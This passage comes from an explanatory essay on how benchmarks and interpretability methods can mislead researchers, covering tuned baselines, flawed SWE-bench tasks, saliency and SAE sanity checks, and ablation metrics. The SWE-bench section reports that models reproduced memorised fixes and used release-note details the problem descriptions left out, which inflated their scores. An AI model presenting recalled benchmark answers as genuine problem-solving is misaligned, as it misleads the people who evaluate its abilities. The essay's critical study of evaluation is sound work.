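A system with 70% on the old pictures therefore gets about 57.5% on the new ones, and a system with 80% gets about 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grows to 11.1 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so leads grew even more. If the later systems had succeeded by fitting the old test images, they should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new pictures were a little harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

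This is good evidence that the benchmarks identified better classifiers, even if the percentages shouldn't have been taken literally. However, each entry in these rankings is a whole system, with its own architecture, training schedule and tricks. A ranking can therefore identify the best system even when the researchers who built it are wrong about which of these made it better.

### Gains that came from tuning

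A clear case of this mistake occurred in language modelling. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. The usual design was the LSTM, published in 1997, but by 2017 researchers had reported better scores with newer designs. These included the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had selected from thousands of candidates.

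Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, asked how much of the improvement came from hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the strength of measures against overfitting. They gave all three designs the same number of weights and used the same automatic tuner to choose the settings, running on the order of 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

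| Design | Earlier published result (24–28 million weights) | After equal tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the oldest, the LSTM, improved most, moving from last place to first. Retraining with different random starting points changed the scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the RHN is not due to chance. On a larger dataset the three designs were almost level. The LSTM probably trailed the RHN at first because the RHN's inventors had tuned their own design more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Melis and colleagues call this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. They admit that their setup might favour LSTMs, but *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), by Merity and colleagues,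 independently reached 57.3 with a well-tuned LSTM.

Narang and colleagues found a similar problem with Transformers. They implemented several dozen published modifications in one codebase and tested each against a baseline of 223 million weights, keeping the settings fixed. Most modifications gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, made the network larger or slower, or had originally been developed in that same codebase. To check whether faulty reimplementation explained the results, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, all confirming that the code was correct.

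Fixed settings could also have hurt modifications that need different ones. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its initial result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They add that a truly useful change should not need delicate tuning. That is a reasonable demand for a product, but testing one modification doesn't rule out that others suffered, and the LSTM's scores show how much settings can matter.

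Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, instead tuned both AdamW, the optimization algorithm most developers used to train language models, and ten rivals. The inventors of rival algorithms had claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. For models with up to about 500 million weights, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the changes that helped. They then used the pattern in the best settings to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. They measured each rival's speed-up by dividing the amount of text AdamW needed to reach a certain loss by the amount the rival needed.

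No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion weights the best rivals were about 1.1 times as fast, and this no longer improved scores on other tasks (Muon, one of the strongest rivals, averaged 67.0 and AdamW 67.2). Much of the discrepancy arose because several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model of 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. The papers' tests were separate but shared this fault, as in the last part of the calculation above.

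Giving every algorithm the same settings would not have been fair either. Lion works best with a weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Even careful comparisons have produced conflicting results. Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time, found that two other algorithms outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used far smaller batches.

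The false gains were more common in papers than in products. Narang and colleagues note that engineers had widely adopted few of the modifications the study tested, and Wen and colleagues say the same of the new optimizers, with the language model Kimi K2 as the main exception. Adoption by engineers, the last step of the selection, seems to have filtered out many of the false gains that earlier steps let through. It may also have kept out some real improvements, because engineers who have seen many inflated claims have reason to ignore a true one.

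### When the benchmark is at fault

So far, we have assumed that a better score means a better system. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half, shows how this assumption can be wrong. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A system receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its repair has to pass tests it cannot see.

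OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, 27.6% of the set, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation, so many correct repairs failed. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
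- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A system that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading systems had little left to gain except on flawed problems.

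Models could score higher on that test by having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which means the models had been trained on them.

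OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A forum user who checked the whole set estimates in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

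Some of these flaws raise scores, because tests that check too little can let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers found this flaw more often than the agents did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

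How much this distorts the selection depends on the flaw. An unsolvable task lowers every score equally and doesn't change the ranking, but a task solvable only from memory favours the systems that have seen it. In both audits, engineers could at least read the code and judge whether it fixed the problem, which was a better check than the benchmark.

A benchmark with perfect labels can still reward the wrong thing. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. He also mentions the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. This is compatible with the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found, because they changed only the pictures, not the task. Results can also depend heavily on the measure. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a standard part of the transformer's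 attention mechanism with a sigmoid function, the loss was only 2.4% worse, but average accuracy on twelve language tasks fell by 16 percentage points.

### What a wrong rationale costs when the method works

Even if the benchmark is sound and the method helps, a wrong rationale can keep researchers from finding better versions of it. Anyone who thought batch normalization works by controlling the variance had little reason to try variants that don't control it, and some of those turned out to work about as well. Researchers can also miss gains when they don't understand a setting well. The learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe worked, so they kept reusing it on small models that could have trained up to twice as fast with a better one. Trial and error eventually found the better value, but an explanation can help researchers decide where to look. Nguyen points to theories of very wide networks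 that predict how the best learning rate changes with a network's size.

A wrong rationale also leads people to work on the wrong thing. If the RHN's score seems to show that its design is better, researchers will naturally try to invent more designs. But Melis and colleagues concluded that the differences in scores came mainly from how easily the networks train and how well people control overfitting. Performance tests usually stop such work eventually, but only after it has used up training runs and months of somebody's time. Shazeer misled nobody in this way, because he declined to explain why the gated linear unit works.

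Performance tests are least able to correct the lack of warning before a method fails. A test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it, and going beyond them takes another test or an explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 recent transformer modifications on models with 1.2 billion weights. If all 19 were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. Two modifications met it, including HybridNorm, which puts normalization before the attention part of each layer and after the other part.

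HybridNorm had ranked second of the 19 in the test at 1.2 billion weights. They then trained it at 3 billion weights, with 28 layers instead of 24, and training collapsed in all three runs, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Just before the collapse, the gradient was the same size as in the healthy baseline, so monitoring it would have given no warning. Zhao and colleagues blame the growth of activation variance with depth when normalization comes after a block, a problem researchers had described in 2020. They did not confirm this by fixing the problem, and other settings might have prevented the collapse. But if they are right, an explanation that had been available for six years identified a danger with depth that the smaller test did not reveal.

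## How a false interpretation passes its tests

An engineer's mistake about a change to a transformer usually shows up in the loss, but a researcher's mistake about what a feature represents is harder to detect. The usual signs of success are an explanation that makes sense to people, a shared theme among the inputs with the strongest activations, a heat map that marks the right object, an SAE that reconstructs activations well, or a high automated score. True and false explanations both often produce these signs. Several studies have shown how this happens by applying the methods to cases where researchers already knew the answer or where there was nothing to find.

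### A chip that engineers fully understand

Jonas and Kording took the first route in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. They then analysed these recordings as neuroscientists analyse recordings from brains.

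One standard analysis looks for what a neuron is "tuned" to. Applied to the chip, it found some transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn. These transistors are not there to signal brightness, though in a brain they would look like cells for brightness. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time, and found that disabling some of them stopped only one of the three games from starting. Such transistors serve simple general functions, such as adding numbers, but a careless reader could conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

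A neural network is not a chip, and training may give single units clearer jobs than designers give single transistors, so the study doesn't show that these analyses fail on brains or networks. But it does show that sensible-looking results are weak evidence of success, since the analyses also gave such results for the chip while missing how it works.

### Ten sentences with a theme

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run a large collection of texts through the network and read the ten that activate the neuron most. If the ten share a theme, researchers take it as the interpretation. Strictly, this method only identifies what the highest-activating texts in that collection have in common.

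In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that represents a sentence by 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, which suggests the label "song titles". Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates, such as the date of an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described somebody pulling an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

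To see how common this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, two annotators to a set. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), and the rest were drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether they were reading top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences in the set | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
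|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The last row suggests that a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence by itself. At least one of the two readers found a pattern in 52% of the random sets. The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with the most generous reporting 1.6 per direction and the strictest about 0.6.

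Overactive imagination can't explain the first two rows, though, because both annotators usually agreed there and the patterns covered more of the sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one subject cluster together, and the sentences furthest in any direction will belong to some cluster. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each. Similarly, many people in the far north of Italy speak German and many in the far north of Finland speak Sámi, but latitude doesn't represent either language. Across the four collections in the study, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

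The evidence for this account is decent but not overwhelming. The researchers measured how much the distances among the top ten sentences overlapped with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours. The overlap was more than twice as high for directions with a pattern (0.026) as for those without one (0.010), but both figures were small.

Some directions in BERT still carry a meaning that holds across different collections of text. For 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words), Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Five groups can fall in 120 orders, of which two are steady, so chance would produce this about 1.7% of the time. In a single collection, it happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token. For 1.9% of pairs it happened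 in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find these directions, because a sentence contains many things besides the concept that put it in the top ten.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. The advice still applies in 2026, because researchers also name SAE features by their strongest examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had found using chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text in the same model.

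### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

When a classifier answers "bird" and the saliency map, a heat map over the photograph, highlights the bird, the explanation looks right because it matches what a person would have pointed at. But a method can produce that match just by tracing the outlines in the photograph.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether a saliency map explains what a network has learned. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, redrawing the map each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains it should change a lot. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. The network can memorize the shuffled labels (the researchers trained it until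 it got more than 95% of the training examples right), but it does no better than guessing on new images. They point out that if a map stayed the same after diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans, it could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomized. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network. The plain gradient (how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly) and GradCAM passed.

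Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave a more confusing result, and a network with two inputs shows why. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 0 is a black background pixel and x₂ = 1 is a white pixel in a handwritten digit. With trained weights (3, 2), the gradient map is (3, 2), and multiplying by the pixels gives (0, 2). With random weights (−1, −2), the gradient map is (−1, −2) and the product is (0, −2). If the picture shows only the size of each number, the two products look identical, because multiplying by the black pixel's 0 removes the first weight from both, and the second weights differ only in sign.

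Adebayo and colleagues found much the same in real networks. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after they randomized many layers. The correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the maps' values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included the signs. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes, some numerical measures detected a difference that people looking at the maps would have missed.

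If a saliency map looks similar for a trained network and a random one, it doesn't count as evidence about the trained network. The map could still be correct, because a good classifier should look at a bird's outline, and a correct map might therefore resemble an edge detector's output. Passing the randomization test also proves little. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, since new weights would give new speckle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

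Researchers still develop saliency methods, and some now run the check on theirs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change greatly when the weights are random. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists later results against such methods, including a 2024 proof that none of them can meet every intuitive requirement across broad classes of models. Lee and colleagues repeat an older complaint that heat maps like these help researchers build intuitions but often yield no claim that an experiment could refute.

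### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Explained variance, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always predicting the average activation. Many researchers have taken a high value as a sign that the SAE found the features the network uses. They reason that if the SAE can use only a few features at a time, the wrong features should reconstruct the activations badly.

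A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a network's activations perfectly without finding the network's own features. Suppose a network has one direction, (1, 0), for "this is a number" and another, (0, 1), for "this is a year". Every year is a number, so the activation for 7 is (1, 0) and the activation for 1984 is (1, 1). An SAE with the two true features needs one of them for 7 and both for 1984. An SAE with the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) also reconstructs both activations perfectly, but needs only one feature each time. Training rewards SAEs for using few features, so it favors the second SAE. That SAE's first feature is active only for numbers that are not years, a category the network doesn't have.

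Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how serious such failures can be by using artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of SAE on these activations, setting each to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

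In the easy version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for 3 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

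TopK's success in the easy version shows that SAEs can do this task. In the realistic version, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 activations, so nobody should expect perfect recovery. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder, which is plausible given what happens with numbers and years above. The experiment does show that someone who saw only the explained variance could not have confidently told TopK's success in the easy version from the failures in the realistic one, let alone guessed that an SAE with an explained variance of 0.67 had found three features.

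### A high automated score

SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the model is given the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

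This is better than reading the top ten, because the new texts include some that activate the feature weakly or not at all. It measures whether a short description predicts when the feature is active. But a feature can be easy to describe without having anything to do with what the network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether the score would detect this. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several untrained versions of each. One was the model before its first training step. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that turn words into vectors and back. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each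 word replaced by a new random vector every time it appeared. They trained SAEs on all of these and scored 100 features from each SAE.

In many settings, especially in the larger models, the untrained networks scored about as well as the trained one. Only the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues also trained the SAEs for some of the models on ten times as much text, but this did not change the overall result.

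One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers". Its strongest examples were about tennis coaches, simulators for training medical staff, and running shoes. A network that understood the text would have some reason to keep these apart, whereas a network with random weights does the same thing to the word's vector every time. The feature is therefore real in a sense. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network largely preserves the structure of its input, and that the SAE may be describing that structure faithfully. Their control supports this reading, because the scores collapsed once a word no longer had a consistent vector. So the automated score reflected something that was there before the network had learned anything.

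Other measures did distinguish the trained networks from the untrained ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, in bits (0 for a feature that responds to one token, 3 for one that responds equally to eight). In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract things, but in untrained ones it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that were both widely spread and easy to explain, a difference the averages had concealed. The score also worked better in small models, and Anthropic's report of October 2023 had found that it could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. So researchers first checked for the illusion in a model where it was weaker than in the bigger models they studied later.

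Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network trained and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. In one variant, they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They trained these SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, mostly with 73,728 features.

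The soft-frozen SAEs performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Their automated score was 0.87 against 0.90, and their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85. They were also close when the researchers picked the single feature that best detected a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review (0.69 against 0.72), and in a test that edits activations to change the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains much of the detection result, since among tens of thousands of features a few will match almost any concept by chance.

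How much this result matters depends on how random a soft-frozen SAE is. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free for training to shape, and the encoder could learn without restriction. The strictly frozen variants were clearly worse at reconstruction, with 0.58 and 0.60 against 0.85. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had an automated score above 0.7. So the scores do respond to learning when the restriction is severe enough, but they can't show that an SAE's directions are the right ones if directions that stayed close to their random starting points score almost as well.

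Neither group concludes that SAEs don't work. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how SAEs are currently evaluated, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained networks may well capture much that random networks lack. As of 2026, SAEs are still popular, their results on practical tasks are mixed, and researchers have good reason to doubt that the standard scores can tell a good SAE from a bad one. A new type of SAE that clearly beat the frozen variants would have stronger evidence in its favour than most published ones do.

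### Repeating a test that can be fooled

Because of these failures, the earlier calculation for proposed changes to a network gives a worse result when applied to claims about what parts of a network do. Suppose 10 out of 100 such claims are true, and a test passes 80% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. On average, 8 true claims and 45 false ones pass, so 85% of the accepted claims are false. The performance test in the earlier example also passed 8 helpful changes on average, but only 4.5 useless ones.

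The 50% figure is made up, but it isn't obviously too pessimistic. When annotators looked for themes in random directions in BERT, they found one in 82% of them.

In most sciences, the natural response is to repeat the test. That would help a little if the errors in each repetition were independent. The second round would leave 6.4 true claims and 22.5 false ones. True claims would not outnumber false ones until the fifth round, by 3.3 to 2.8, and by then the tests would have rejected two thirds of the true claims.

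But an illusion produces the same wrong result each time the test is repeated. Anyone who sorts the same Quora questions by neuron 221 will find the same songs. Suppose all 45 false claims passed because of illusions like this one, while true claims still fail one time in five by chance. Then the second round rejects some true claims and no false ones. A different kind of test does much better, even if it is far from perfect. The table compares these cases with a control experiment that exposes 90% of the illusions.

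| Second test | True claims left | False claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, fresh mistakes | 6.4 | 22.5 | 78% |
| Same test, same illusion | 6.4 | 45 | 88% |
| Control experiment | 6.4 | 4.5 | 41% |

In the second case, the evidence has become slightly worse, even though every surviving claim has now been successfully replicated. Published replications in interpretability are therefore hard to judge without knowing what they changed from the original experiment. Testing on a second dataset would have exposed the song-title illusion, and testing a network with random weights did expose the edge-detector illusion, but neither test would necessarily have caught the other illusion.

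### Statistics for a dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the emotions in the pictures. It had mistakenly tested many places without correcting for their number. Zhao and colleagues did make this correction for their 19 transformer modifications.

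Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT with entirely random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether its activations reflected each sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Several components of the activations correlated significantly with sentiment, and a probe could predict it better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for the number of tests would not be enough here, because the probe had real information to use. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can learn which is which.

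Their remedy is to change what counts as chance. Instead of comparing a result with guessing, a researcher should apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and see how often they do as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

They compared trained models with 20 random networks for each of three kinds of probe. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random networks. Probes for parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) still passed this test in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for where places are on the map passed in the final layers.

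The sentiment result does not show that BERT encodes no information about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. Méloux and colleagues also found that the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger set of random networks might have given a different result.

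The right comparison also depends on the claim. If researchers claim that training taught the network something, they need to compare it with a random network. But if they claim only that the activations contain some information, the random network's activations may contain it too, in which case the claim is true of both. Much of the argument over SAEs on random transformers comes from confusing these two claims.

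Méloux and colleagues consider beating random networks a very low bar. The deeper problem, they argue, is that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, so the data cannot distinguish between them. They propose that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and then report how uncertain the result is, as in a clinical trial. They call the framework tentative, and it is much further from everyday use than the comparison with random networks.

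An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the comparison alone can't settle such cases. A translation model is trained on texts in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model is using people's jobs to predict their sex, or it might stand for "male". Both explanations fit every sentence in the data, and both would pass a comparison with any number of random networks. To find out which is right, someone has to test the model on sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

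## What intervening on a network can settle

To find out whether the translation model's neuron stands for "doctor" or "male", a researcher can test it on new sentences. She can also change the neuron's activation while the network runs and see whether the translation changes.

Researchers' access to networks is the best answer to the complaint that interpretability has no external check. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene on any part of the network at any time. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they explain that a falsifiable explanation yields testable predictions. For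 example, if someone claims that certain attention heads pick out the right name, removing those heads should make the network worse at picking it out, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

Access alone isn't enough, though. Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor in their chip, and the results still suggested the wrong conclusion about Donkey Kong. Whether an intervention settles a question depends on which intervention a researcher chooses and what she claims to have learned from it.

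### Removing, replacing and scoring

The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its activation to zero and let the rest of the network run as usual. But the activation may never be zero in normal use, so many researchers replace it with its average over many inputs or its value on some other input.

Activation patching uses another input chosen for the purpose. Take the earlier prompt in which Tom hands over the bag, so that the next word should be "Ann", and a corrupted version in which Ann hands it over. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs:

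1. Run the network on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but swap in one component's activation from the other run and let everything after it compute normally.

If replacing a component's activation in the original run with the one from the corrupted run makes the answer wrong, the component was necessary in the original run. Its original activation was sufficient in the corrupted run if inserting it there restores the answer "Ann".

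When researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, they usually report the result as a faithfulness score. For the circuit that picks out names, the score uses the network's logits, the numbers it assigns to possible next words before turning them into probabilities:

score = 100% × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full network)

Suppose the full network gives "Ann" a logit of 15 and "Tom" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logits are 14 and 11, a difference of 3, so the score is 3/4, or 75%. A score of 100% means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full network's, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

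Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, because it compares outputs. They want explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps of the explanation also match what happens inside the network. A circuit could score 100% on the first measure even if the researcher is wrong about what each head does.

### An explanation that could have failed

One successful test involved the network that adds modulo 113 by combining angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13. One step around a circle with 113 positions is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network does this at several frequencies at once, each with its own step size, which could be five times as large, for example.

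In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified a few key frequencies that the network seemed to use to add numbers. If it did use them, it should still add well without the other frequencies and badly without the key ones. To test this, they measured the loss after removing all the other frequencies, and again after removing the key ones.

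They also followed both measures through training. The network first memorized its training examples, getting all of them right while failing on new sums. Much later, its accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped, which is known as grokking. Both measures had been improving steadily before the jump. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain that the components for the general method had already formed, but interference from the memorized answers was still hiding them. The explanation let researchers detect progress that did not show up in accuracy on held-out examples, the usual performance test.

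This was a one-layer network doing a task that mathematicians understand completely, and the result doesn't even cover every network that learns the task, so each network needs its own test. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), later work found that transformers solve modular addition by one of two algorithms, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza.

### Components that cover for each other

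Larger networks often contain redundant components. Suppose that units A and B both detect which name has occurred twice, and that the network answers correctly as long as either one works. Removing only one changes nothing, so someone who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. Restoring either unit alone in a run where neither works brings back the right answer, so patching in this direction identifies both.

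Testing combinations of units would also reveal the pair, but each added unit doubles the number of combinations. Twelve units have 4,096 combinations, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the language model in which researchers found the name circuit, have about 2 × 10⁴³.

That circuit includes backup heads, which take over when someone ablates the main ones. Researchers have also described a "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a removed layer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites both findings as reasons a single ablation can overstate or understate a component's role.

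Researchers can also use self-repair to excuse a failed prediction. If removing a head has no effect, they can always suppose that another component took over. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit contrary results. A researcher who attributes the result to a backup head can meet this standard by identifying that head and predicting that removing both heads will eliminate the behaviour.

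Yavuz's own small experiment started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary, and tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three smaller models on similar two-step questions. Replacing the activations of all 12 with those from the first step of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets that shared no neurons could each do this alone.

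The 12 neurons can change the answer, but it would be wrong to call them the place where the network stores it. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

### What the score depends on

In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a small model answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so zeroing them removed something the model needs for all of these questions, not information about a particular capital such as Paris.

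Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much such choices affect published scores. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the name circuit, whose discoverers had reported 87%:

- The discoverers had ablated whole components. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis.
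- Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of an average, lowered the scores.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit was supposed to be inactive, lowered them as well.

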